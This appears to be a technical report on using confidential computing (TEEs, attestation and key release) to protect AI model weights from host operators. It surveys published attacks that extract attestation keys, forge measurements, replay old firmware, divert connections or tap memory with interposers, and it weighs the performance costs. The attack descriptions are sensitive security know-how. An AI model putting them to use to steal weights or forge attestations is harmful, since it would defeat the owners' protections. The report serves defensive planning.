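Each chip has a secret *root seed* set in its hardware during manufacturing. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly to derive the key, with more rounds for older software. In a simplified example where the highest version number is 255, version 21 gets the result of 234 rounds and version 20 gets the result of 235. Anyone who takes over version 20 can hash its value again to get version 19's, but they can't reverse the hash to get version 21's, so they can't use the old software to forge a newer version's signature.

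This fails if an attacker gets the seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from a Zen 3 server chip, code-named Milan, using only software. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw in how it decrypts its firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details, and nobody had publicly shown how to exploit it. They then found that AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly stopped it from writing to fuses. They found two independent ways to use that mistake to recover the full seed.

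An attacker who has the seed can compute the attestation key for every version and claim to have installed any update AMD releases. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, notes that AMD patched the flaw that gave the researchers their initial access. A patch may prevent some future extractions, but it can't change the seed in an existing chip or undo an earlier extraction.

An attacker can create valid attestations with keys from any one genuine chip, so they don't need the seed of the server that is supposed to run the model. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) made this point about earlier attacks that required physical access. Someone could buy a used Milan server, extract its seed, and use a laptop to sign attestations for a protected machine that doesn't exist.

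The owner can refuse keys to all Milan chips or release them only to specific chips that the key holders have approved. Approving specific chips stops someone who buys a used server, but not a host operator who extracts the seed from an approved Milan server, so refusing keys to the whole generation is safer.

### Bringing back old software

An attacker can sometimes get a key with a truthful attestation. Suppose reviewers approve version 1 of a loader in March. In June, someone discovers that a malformed request makes the loader reveal part of its memory. The reviewers approve version 2 but leave version 1 on the approved list so that servers can switch over gradually. An attacker who controls a server can then run version 1, attest to it truthfully, receive the key, and use the malformed request to try to read the key from memory.

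The host operator still has a copy of version 1. In August, the operator starts it on a processor with every available security update. The hardware reports the correct measurement, which is on the approved list, so the key service releases the key. The operator then exploits the flaw from June and reads the key from memory. The discovery of the flaw didn't invalidate the developer's signature on version 1.

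If the list of approved programs only grows, an attacker can pick the weakest program that reviewers have ever approved. After 20 versions, one serious flaw in any of them could expose the newest model. Reviewers therefore have to remove old versions from the list. Removal only stops servers running that version from getting the key later, so the owner must also let the leases of servers already running it expire. If someone has already used an old version to get the data key, removing that version won't protect the copy of the model that the key decrypts.

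The host can also reinstall an old release of the platform firmware that has a valid AMD signature, and Shen and Qin treat this as part of the standard threat to confidential computing. AMD's versioned keys reveal the downgrade, but the key service won't reject it unless the policy sets a minimum version for each component. Someone has to raise those minimums as new fixes arrive.

Raising the minimum version can interrupt service. If a host hasn't installed the update yet, its servers can't restart, and they can't renew their leases if renewal requires a new attestation. A gradual changeover avoids the outage but leaves the flawed version usable for longer. For a valuable model, the owner should set a date for removing the flawed version when approving its replacement.

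### Diverting a connection to another machine

The host also controls the network, so it can divert an attested connection to a different machine. A basic attestation check shows that an approved program is running on a genuine chip, but not that the chip belongs to the server the owner meant to use.

Suppose the owner rents server A, which is fully updated and secure. The host also has server B, from which it has extracted the attestation key. When the key service tries to contact A, the host sends the connection to B. A program on B creates a new key pair, and the host uses the extracted key to sign an attestation that contains the program's public key, the key service's nonce and the approved measurement.

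The usual defenses don't prevent this. The nonce proves that the attestation is new, but the attestation in this attack is new. Encrypting the data key with the public key ensures that only the requesting program can read the data key, but that program is on B. One compromised machine can therefore endanger a model that was meant to run only on secure machines.

The key service can prevent this by checking the chip's identity against the list in the key holders' approval. AMD also lets cloud companies load their own signing key, so an owner who wants to distinguish individual machines should insist on the chip's key. However, if the host has extracted A's own key, any other machine can impersonate A.

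### GPUs and Intel processors

The software weaknesses reported in NVIDIA's confidential mode are less serious than the attacks on AMD processors. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted command details and readable control registers, but these don't give the host the weights.

The GPU's dependence on the main processor is a bigger problem. The virtual machine holds the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, so an attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory may be able to decrypt that traffic. The GPU can still produce a genuine attestation during the attack, because the attack doesn't change the GPU.

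Having the key service check the GPU's attestation directly doesn't fix the problem either, because a malicious host can attach a genuine GPU and still have the key service send the data key to a malicious program on the main processor. To rule this out, the GPU would have to obtain the key and decrypt the weights itself, which NVIDIA's current design does not do.

Switching from AMD to Intel avoids these particular attacks, but Intel's TDX has had its own problems. In November 2026, Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that some fixes for the two companies' products were still pending or unavailable.

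The number of published attacks is also a poor way to compare AMD with Intel, because AMD's documentation and open-source code made its chips much easier to study. Schlüter and colleagues considered analyzing Intel's internal network too, but found it infeasible because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. XCA calls it an open question whether Intel and Arm have flaws similar to BreakFAST.

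### Leaks that the promise doesn't cover

Some attacks use a *side channel* instead of reading protected memory directly. They infer a secret from an effect of the computation, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses.

AMD excludes at least some of these attacks from what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers research on attacks in which a hypervisor uses features for monitoring and dividing the processor's cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers all of the techniques in that research out of scope, so owners of the weights may never get a patch for them.

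Side channels are usually too slow to copy a large model, but they may be fast enough to leak the much smaller key that encrypts its weights. PowerHooK uses software to measure the processor's power consumption and can recover bytes of an AES key, the kind used to encrypt the weights. AMD responded in a bulletin that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and that the attack relied on access to a power-measurement interface.

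Intel's processors have side channels too. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to a study of side channels in Intel's TDX, advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on it. The loader's reviewers should check that its code follows both recommendations, especially where it handles the data key.

### Does patching keep up?

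Defenders of confidential computing can reply that vendors patch most software flaws and that attestation lets an owner require the patch. AMD's record partly supports this:

| Attack | AMD's fixes for servers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | June to December 2025 | January 15, 2026 |
| Fabricked | December 2025 for Milan | April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | May 12, 2026 |
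| Skyfall | Microcode dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 |
| Mior | Security firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |

BreakFAST is the best case for defenders. The researchers reported it on September 26, 2025, and AMD delivered the last of its main server fixes 80 days later. Server makers and host operators then had almost five months to install the firmware before the attack became public. AMD's bulletin (2026) lists minimum version values that a key service can require. An unpatched server can't fake those values unless the attacker has the root seed.

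In its summary of Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* mentions only some Zen 5 products. *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a list from the German server maker Thomas-Krenn, also includes a December 2025 Fabricked fix for the older Milan chips. An owner who relied on AMD's summary could have overlooked those chips.

Servers could also have stayed vulnerable after AMD's dates. For platform firmware, those dates show when AMD gave the update to server makers, who then had to prepare their own versions. The host operator then had to install the update, and a malicious operator has good reason not to. The owner can press for the update only by withholding the key until the server attests to the new version.

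That requires knowing which version to demand. AMD published its StackWarp bulletin on January 15, 2026, but didn't add the attestation values until February 27. It also rated the flaw as low severity under one version of the standard scoring system, in a score that counted no loss of confidentiality, although researchers had used the flaw to reconstruct a private key. For an owner protecting weights, it is safer to require each new security update soon after release than to wait for a bulletin or rely on its severity score, even if this sometimes shuts out a host that is slow to update.

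The November attacks left less time to respond. AMD had partial fixes from August, but when Mior became public, server makers were not due to get the platform firmware until the following month. An owner who insisted on the complete fix would have had to stop releasing keys to affected servers in the meantime.

Fixes can also leave related attacks open. Skyfall uses gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025. Fabricked and Mior followed *RMPocalypse* (2025), which had already compromised the same memory-ownership table on every generation that supports SEV-SNP. Mior works even on servers with the Fabricked fix. Three successful attacks on one table in little more than a year suggest there may be more.

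All these dates start with a researcher reporting the flaw. A host operator or intelligence service that found BreakFAST first and kept quiet could have used it before AMD knew about it. A later patch would still protect future data for many services, but one successful theft of a model's weights is enough, because no update can make them secret again.

Fabricked and Mior have to corrupt the memory table as the server starts, so the owner can stop them by requiring fixed firmware before releasing a key. StackWarp, however, can affect a virtual machine that is already running. If someone discovers a similar flaw next year, servers that passed attestation today may still have the weights in memory. Leases that require a new attestation at each renewal would let the owner cut off outdated servers run by honest hosts within hours. They would not stop a malicious host from exploiting the flaw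 before the lease ran out, or from freezing a server with the weights still in memory.

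## Can someone with physical access to the server get the weights out?

A server's memory sits on removable modules that plug into the motherboard, so everything the processor writes to memory crosses exposed wiring. A TEE encrypts this traffic, but someone who opens the case can install an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, and record or alter the encrypted data as it passes. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four such attacks on the TEEs in Intel's and AMD's server processors. The parts cost about $50 to $1,000.

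### Why large encrypted memory is weaker

The attacks exploit a trade-off between security and memory size. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel weakened its memory encryption when it moved TEEs from personal computers to servers, in order to cover up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The older chips encrypted the same data differently each time they wrote it. They could also check whether a value read from memory was the latest one, a property called *freshness*.

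Both features need a record of every write. If a processor kept an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block of memory and mixed the counter into the encryption, a terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters. These wouldn't fit inside the processor, so they would have to go in the same exposed memory. The processor would then need more counters to check that nobody had restored old ones, and so on up to a value small enough to keep on the chip, so a single read could require several others.

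Server processors avoid this overhead with *deterministic* encryption, in which the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data but can recognize repeats. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, an eavesdropper who has learned the encrypted form of each can read every later answer stored there.

Without freshness, the processor also accepts old data. Suppose an account holds $100 on Monday and $5 on Tuesday. An attacker who puts back Monday's encrypted block restores the $100, because the old block still decrypts correctly.

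Recognizing repeated encrypted blocks works much better for stealing a small secret, such as an attestation key, than for stealing the weights. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold 32 four-bit weights, so there are far too many possible blocks to catalog. But an attacker who steals an attestation key can use it to trick the key service into sending the data key.

### Four attacks and what they cost

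The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, both made public at the end of September 2025, work on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. Battering RAM uses a $50 interposer board that behaves normally while the server starts. Later, the attacker flips a switch and the board redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that on Intel's SGX, the researchers replayed a victim's encrypted data into their own TEE and read it. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting, and the hardware then attested that the malicious machine was genuine. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university behind the work, warns that a data center maintenance worker could give an attacker access, and that the attack leaves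 no trace.

WireTap, an attack that observes data without changing it, extracted a signing key from an Intel SGX server in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers used the key to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private. The network accepted their forged attestation and sent them its secret seed. A service that releases decryption keys for model weights would receive the same kind of request.

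In October 2025 the WireTap team extended its method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The new attack, TEE.fail, also cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand lab equipment. Their interposer covered only a small part of the server's memory, so they also needed control of the operating system, which a host operator already has, to steer the right data into that part.

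TEE.fail recovers a secret key while the processor is signing with it. The signing program processes the key a few bits at a time and looks up a table entry for each piece. Deterministic encryption makes the entries recognizable, so the order of the lookups reveals the key. One signature was enough to extract the Intel key that certifies a processor's attestation keys, from a server with every available update and Intel's highest trust status. With that key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE.

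Their result on AMD's Zen 5 chips was narrower because they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. The program used constant-time code, which AMD recommends as a defense against side channels, and the processor had a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Neither defense stopped the attack, which used a board attached to the memory wiring.

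The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU's security. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, accepted it and then ran without any TEE protection. A GPU's attestation shows that a genuine chip exists and is in confidential mode, but the owner depends on the software in the virtual machine to confirm that the chip is in the same server. A key service could therefore accept one forged attestation and one borrowed one, and send the data key to an ordinary computer.

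Sources disagree on how long TEE.fail takes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives three minutes, while the Ritual employee's essay gives about 15. The researchers' conference summary doesn't give a time. The difference matters for a technician on a short visit, but not for a host operator, who can take all day.

DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, makes the memory module discard chosen writes, so the old data stays in place and the processor does not detect the failure. Parts for the attack board cost $159, not counting assembly or research (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the board and can do everything else remotely. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX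 and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to alter DDR5 traffic rather than only read it.

On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps a map of which memory belongs to which virtual machine. When the firmware extends the map, it first writes blank entries. DDRop drops those writes, so data that the attacker left there beforehand becomes part of the map, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways:

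- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as plaintext, and put everything back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and the victim's attestation didn't change.
- They overwrote the measurement of a malicious virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. The hardware then signed a valid attestation for software that wasn't running.

TDX has an optional stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, that prevents the attack on another virtual machine but not the forged measurement. An owner should still require this setting, but the forgery is the more useful attack against a locked model, because the host can use it to collect the data key without touching an honest server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can also interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines, but they claim forged attestations only for TDX.

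| Attack | Memory | Parts | Physical access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to the motherboard | Reads SGX data; makes SEV-SNP attest a malicious virtual machine |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Extracts a signing key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | 3 or 15 minutes, depending on the account | Extracts the key behind Intel's SGX and TDX attestations |
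| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | One visit of a few minutes | Reads memory and forges measurements on Intel TDX |

None of these attacks reads a GPU's own memory. Fitting an interposer also normally means switching the server off, which clears any weights it has loaded, so the attacker has to wait for the server to restart and request the key again. Key holders could require an inspection after every unplanned shutdown before releasing the key again. This would be inconvenient in a large data center, and it wouldn't catch an interposer installed before the server was delivered.

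### Why the vendors won't repair it

Intel and AMD don't count this as a failure of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It covers fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

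According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't fix current processors by updating their microcode, the instructions that control how a processor carries out some operations. The memory encryption engine is a separate circuit on the path to memory, and new microcode can't change that circuit to keep counters for a terabyte of data. The weakness will therefore last as long as the server does. A key service that requires the latest security version can block many software attacks, but the TEE.fail server would have met that requirement.

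The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the physical security of a cloud company's buildings and mainly worries about hackers or other customers on the same server. But as De Meulemeester and colleagues point out, it is hard to reconcile with the promise that confidential computing protects data even from the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the servers. The TEE.fail team advises users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

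The vendors' position also means that neither company's TEE meets RAND's condition about physical attack.

### Guards, lists and signed statements

If the processor can't resist a physical attack, somebody has to keep attackers away from it, most obviously with guards, and the owner of the weights needs evidence that this is being done. The Ritual employee's essay describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would struggle to get an interposer past these defenses, and an insider would probably need accomplices, who might reveal the plan.

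But guards work for the host operator, so they offer little protection if the operator orders the attack or a government orders the operator to cooperate. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, argues in a passage quoted in the essay that a cloud company has strong commercial reasons not to steal from its customers, since one whistleblower could destroy a multibillion-dollar business. She also thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the need to trust the host, because no security layer has ever been completely secure.

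Her commercial argument is persuasive for a large cloud company with thousands of customers, but much weaker for a bank, a ministry or a competitor that runs a locked model in its own server room. Such a customer has no hosting business to lose and can work on the machine in private for weeks. NVIDIA's reference architecture serves these customers, so physical attacks are a particular problem for the main commercial use of locked weights.

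A list of approved processors stops someone who buys a server and extracts its key at home, but it doesn't stop a host that extracts the key from a listed chip. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing only chips known to be in physically secure places, and several blockchain projects are adopting such lists. For a locked model, the list also has to include the GPUs, and the key holders have to record which GPUs are in which server.

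Custody statements are meant to serve the same purpose at a larger scale. The operator signs a statement that it controls the chip with a certain identity, and the key service checks the signature along with the attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains why an attestation alone doesn't show who controls the chip. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and get an attestation that looks as if it came from a Google data center. Microsoft's cloud does add an operator's signature. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro system, but Nitro doesn't use encryption to protect memory from Amazon itself.

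Intel has published a standard for custody statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, but according to the essay, the tools for using it hadn't shipped and AMD had announced no equivalent. A factory reset gives the chip a new identity, so the old statement no longer applies and a key stolen before the reset stops working. This helps an honest operator recover from a break-in, but a dishonest one can steal the new key as well and sign another statement, though the signature would identify whom to sue.

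For proof of location, a project called Proof of Cloud has human witnesses check that a particular chip is under a particular provider's control. The project also plans a cryptographic check designed for cases where the hypervisor is malicious, and a level with continuous monitoring, but neither was running when the essay was published. The witnesses have to check processors one at a time, which the essay describes as too slow for large networks, though an AI developer with a few hundred servers could manage it.

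A witness's visit shows where the chip was that day, but a host could install the DDRop board in minutes after the witness leaves. Against a hostile host, location evidence is useful only if someone independent keeps watching or seals the server so that opening it leaves a mark.

| Safeguard | Attacker with their own server | Intruder or technician at an honest host | Hostile host operator |
|---|---|---|---|
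| Guarded data center | No | Yes, though insiders may get through | No |
| List of approved processors | Yes | No | No, if its chips are on the list |
| Operator's custody statement | Yes | Only after a reset | No, because the attacker signs it |
| Proof of location | Yes | Only with continuous monitoring | Only if independent people keep watching |

According to the essay, every blockchain network that depended on attestation and published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had controls besides attestation on who could join or added them afterward. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation.

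If the company runs its own servers, the chief executive who wants an unrecorded deployment is also a hostile host. Even without the key holders' votes, the executive might be able to send a technician into the server room. To prevent this, an outside organization has to share control of the room as well as the key, for example by controlling one of two locks on the server cage and reviewing the camera footage itself.

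### Why more servers mean more risk

Every server that runs the model receives the data key, so an attacker could steal it from any of them. Suppose M approved machines each have an independent chance p of a breach in a given year. The chance that one machine avoids a breach is 1−p, and the chance that all of them do is (1−p)^M, so the chance of at least one breach is 1−(1−p)^M.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p. They assume a yearly chance of 0.1%, or one in a thousand, for each machine:

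| Approved machines | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

A popular service could plausibly run on a thousand servers with eight GPUs each. Over three years at the same rate, the chance of at least one breach would reach 95%.

Real breaches wouldn't be independent. If all the machines share one building and one security team, they are likely to be breached together or not at all, and the chance of at least one breach falls below 63%. If security varies between sites, though, an attacker can look for the weakest one. Suppose 990 machines each have a 0.01% chance of being breached in a year, and ten machines in a badly guarded building each have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one breach is then about 46%, compared with about 9% without those ten machines.

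If the host operator is the attacker, p is close to 1 for every machine in its building, and the number of machines hardly matters. The calculation also assumes a list of approved chips. Without that list, M would include every chip of an accepted type anywhere in the world.

Adding operators weakens secrecy, as the Ritual employee's essay points out, because each operator that holds a secret is another single point of failure. With locked weights, a breach at any one of them can expose the whole model permanently. Adding operators can strengthen some other guarantees. For example, if several operators run the same program and one of them cheats, an honest operator can notice that the answers differ.

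An owner can reduce the risk by running the most dangerous models on fewer machines. If a model is spread across several servers, the owner could also encrypt each server's portion with a separate data key and release that key only to that server's chip. One breach would then expose only part of the model. Neither measure helps much for a model that millions of people use, because the service needs many complete copies. To bring the yearly chance of at least one breach among 1,000 machines down to 1%, the owner would have to cut the chance for each machine to about one in 100,000.

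## What does it cost, and are there cheaper ways?

A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic at almost exactly its normal speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data that enters and leaves the chip. A model that keeps its data on the chip loses very little speed, while one that constantly moves data can lose a third or more. In the best published results on current hardware, answering requests slows by 1 to 3%, and training slows by more. Slower debugging, delayed restarts and dependence on one chip maker are harder to quantify.

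### Speed on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who used one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test with confidential mode on and off, on the same disks, model files and GPUs. Throughput here means the number of tokens per second a server produces for all its users combined.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
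| Answering requests on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13%, or 24% more time in one test with 8-bit numbers |

A service that needs 1,000 ordinary servers would need about 1,031 at a 3% loss and 1,538 at a 35% loss, so tuning the software makes a large difference to the bill. A 90-day training run would take roughly 9 to 12 days longer.

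Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits from low figures. The paired tests are a good safeguard, and the paper includes many unflattering results. But the four- and eight-GPU figures come from a favorable workload, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4%.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start, or traffic between servers. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that adding attestation did not slow an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 GPU that was already in confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for traffic between confidential H100 servers, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. That limit could matter a great deal for the largest models. The biggest model Asad and Grunseid tested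 fit on one server, but it had 397 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3.

### Where the time goes

Asad and Grunseid trace the losses to two causes: a fixed charge for each command and encrypted traffic between GPUs.

The main processor runs a GPU by sending it commands, such as an instruction to multiply two blocks of numbers. In confidential mode the two chips encrypt these commands, and sending one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, producing the next token for a group of users took about 180 commands. When the processor sent them one by one, confidential mode made this step take 2.4 times as long. NVIDIA's software has a feature called a CUDA graph, which records the whole sequence so that the GPU can replay it on a single command. With CUDA graphs, the slowdown was 4%.

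Real software usually falls in between. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, splits its recording at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) and still sends about 185 commands per step. At 12.25 microseconds each, these should add 2.3 milliseconds, which matches the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. This test handled only eight requests at a time. The added time stays about the same when more requests share a step, so Asad and Grunseid expect a busy server to lose closer to 15%. They treat 12 microseconds as a minimum because the added time per command was about 31 microseconds on an eight-GPU setup.

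Confidential mode also prevents a common way of hiding delays. A GPU normally starts on the next token while the processor is still copying out the previous one. In confidential mode, the copy holds up the program that issues the next commands, so the GPU sits idle. This explains most of the 34 to 39% loss with standard software. Moving the copy to a separate thread, along with some smaller fixes, removed nearly all of the loss. The two single-GPU results in the table come from different models, and the model run with tuned software is nine times larger, which could make the fixes look more effective than they are. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the fixes cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without confidential mode.

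Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced link speed by 10 to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long. Developers often give each GPU a slice of every layer, so the GPUs have to combine their results at each layer. This traffic is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, and a long answer spreads the delay over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, but an owner can't do this with a model that needs all eight. The same traffic also explains the loss in training.

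Confidential mode takes up 0.7 GB of a B200's 183 GB of usable memory. Asad and Grunseid also say that it doesn't affect energy use, but their figures support this only for tuned software. With standard software, confidential mode lowered the GPU's power draw from 687 to 543 watts, but it also cut token output by 39%, so each token took about 29% more GPU energy.

### Other measurements

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the B300, a later Blackwell chip. They work for Phala, which also sells confidential computing. With default settings, a busy server lost 13 to 28% of its throughput, while a server with idle time between requests lost only 1%. Most of their results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

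Changing one scheduling setting raised a protected server's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, which is still 9% below the 4,522 that an unprotected server reached at its best setting. Yin and Wang don't attribute the remaining gap to confidential mode, because the new setting slows an unprotected server almost as much, but an owner who turns on the protection still loses that 9%.

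The two Blackwell studies disagree about the main cause of the loss with default software. Yin and Wang found that sending commands took about as long in both modes. They attribute the loss to small data transfers for which the software sets aside new memory each time. In one test, 1,138 of these transfers accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Engineers need to know the cause to choose the right fix, but both teams recovered much of the loss by changing software.

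Faster chips may make the problem worse. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU and 26% on the B300, because the B300 computes faster but the encrypted path to it has barely improved.

Results from the older H100 also vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured losses of 4 to 8% in 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, as a percentage of the slower, protected server's throughput. Those figures show how much extra capacity an owner would need. As a percentage of the ordinary server's throughput, the losses were 15% and 17.5%.

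The researchers, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, also found that with the larger model, the protected server stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests and the ordinary one at about 40. At 32 requests, users typically waited 21 seconds for the first token on the protected server, compared with three seconds on the ordinary one. An owner who tested only with light traffic would miss this delay. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity.

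NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid show that this is achievable, but an owner who runs standard software with default settings should expect much lower performance.

### Costs that a speed test misses

Debugging takes longer without the GPU profiler and precise timers. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timing function could report negative durations. Some software times several versions of a calculation and keeps the fastest, so bad timings can make it choose a slow one. Earlier tests could also leave a GPU in a faulty state. One workload seemed to lose 16% of its performance when the real loss was 2%, and Asad and Grunseid had to reboot before each test to get clean results. On a locked server, every reboot also requires another request for the key.

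Diagnosing failures is a bigger worry. If an ordinary server starts giving garbled answers, an engineer can log in, pause the program and copy its memory for study. A locked server has to prevent all of this, since the memory contains the weights. The engineer can read whatever logs the approved program produces, or restart the server and lose the evidence. Anything more requires a diagnostic version of the program, which needs its own approval. The owner could get one approved in advance, but reviewers would have to make sure that its extra output can't reveal the weights.

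How much capacity the owner loses while servers wait for approval depends on the rules the key holders set. If they approve a number of instances in advance, the key service can replace a crashed server automatically. If they vote on every restart, the loss from routine failures is still small. With 1,000 servers that each restart once a month and wait an hour for approval, the owner loses about 0.14% of capacity, but the key holders have to vote more than 30 times a day.

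A power failure that stops every server at once is much worse, because the whole service stays down until enough key holders respond. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 80% chance of answering within an hour at night. The chance of getting at least three approvals in that hour is 94%. It falls to 74% if the rules require four approvals and 33% if they require all five. None of the performance studies measured such delays, so an owner would have to rehearse an outage to measure them.

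Loading the model adds to the wait. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto one protected GPU. Their own loader, which sends data over several protected channels at once, took 8.4 seconds. At the default loader's rate of about 0.22 gigabytes per second, loading Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes through a single channel would take almost two hours. Loading several GPUs in parallel would shorten this, but an owner would still want a faster loader in place before the first outage.

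### Which AI chips offer this protection?

NVIDIA is the only major supplier whose AI chips already have their own confidential mode, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1's early 2026 survey of public documentation. Google has announced a new chip since then.

| Chips | Protection |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Confidential mode on the GPU |
| AMD Instinct | No TEE on the GPU; the server processor's TEE can extend an encrypted connection to it |
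| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No equivalent in public documentation as of early 2026; Amazon's Nitro system isolates the server |
| Google TPU | TPU 8tx announced for confidential inference, but not yet available |

On AMD's GPUs, security depends on the server processor and the link to the GPU. Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEE in AMD's server processors, and in this arrangement the GPU has no TEE of its own. Amazon can check that a server is running approved software before it decrypts the weights, but the AI chip doesn't protect them afterward.

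Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8tx as "optimized for secure and confidential inference" and lists it as "coming soon". It doesn't explain how the chip will protect weights, so an owner can't yet compare it with NVIDIA's GPUs. For now, Google Cloud offers confidential machines that use NVIDIA GPUs with AMD or Intel processors.

This is awkward for developers who use several kinds of chips. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy from AMD and Broadcom as well as NVIDIA. A thief needs only the copy on the least protected chip. A developer can keep its most valuable model on NVIDIA's hardware, but it then gives up some computing capacity and bargaining power. *CloakLM* puts NVIDIA's share of the accelerator market at about 92%.

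Depending on one supplier is also a security risk. If someone found a serious flaw in NVIDIA's confidential mode, the owner would have to stop releasing keys to the affected GPUs, and no other company's chips could take over the work. Competition from Google might eventually help, but the owner would then have to maintain and review a second set of software.

NVIDIA's own protection has gaps too. On a B300 server, the host runs the software that controls how the switches route traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang found that the customer could check the GPUs' attestations but couldn't verify the routing software or the routes it set.

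### Running a small model without a GPU

A small model may not need a protected GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* also tested the TEEs in Intel's server processors and found that they reduced throughput by under 10% when the model ran on a single processor. At 2025 rental prices, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected processor when handling few requests at a time, but the costs evened out at around 128 simultaneous requests.

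Running the model in a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE), without a GPU, works for a 7-billion-parameter model with light use. A 70-billion-parameter model needed the memory of two CPUs and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. A frontier model would be far slower. Leaving out the GPU also doesn't prevent attacks on the CPU's TEE.

### Computing without decrypting

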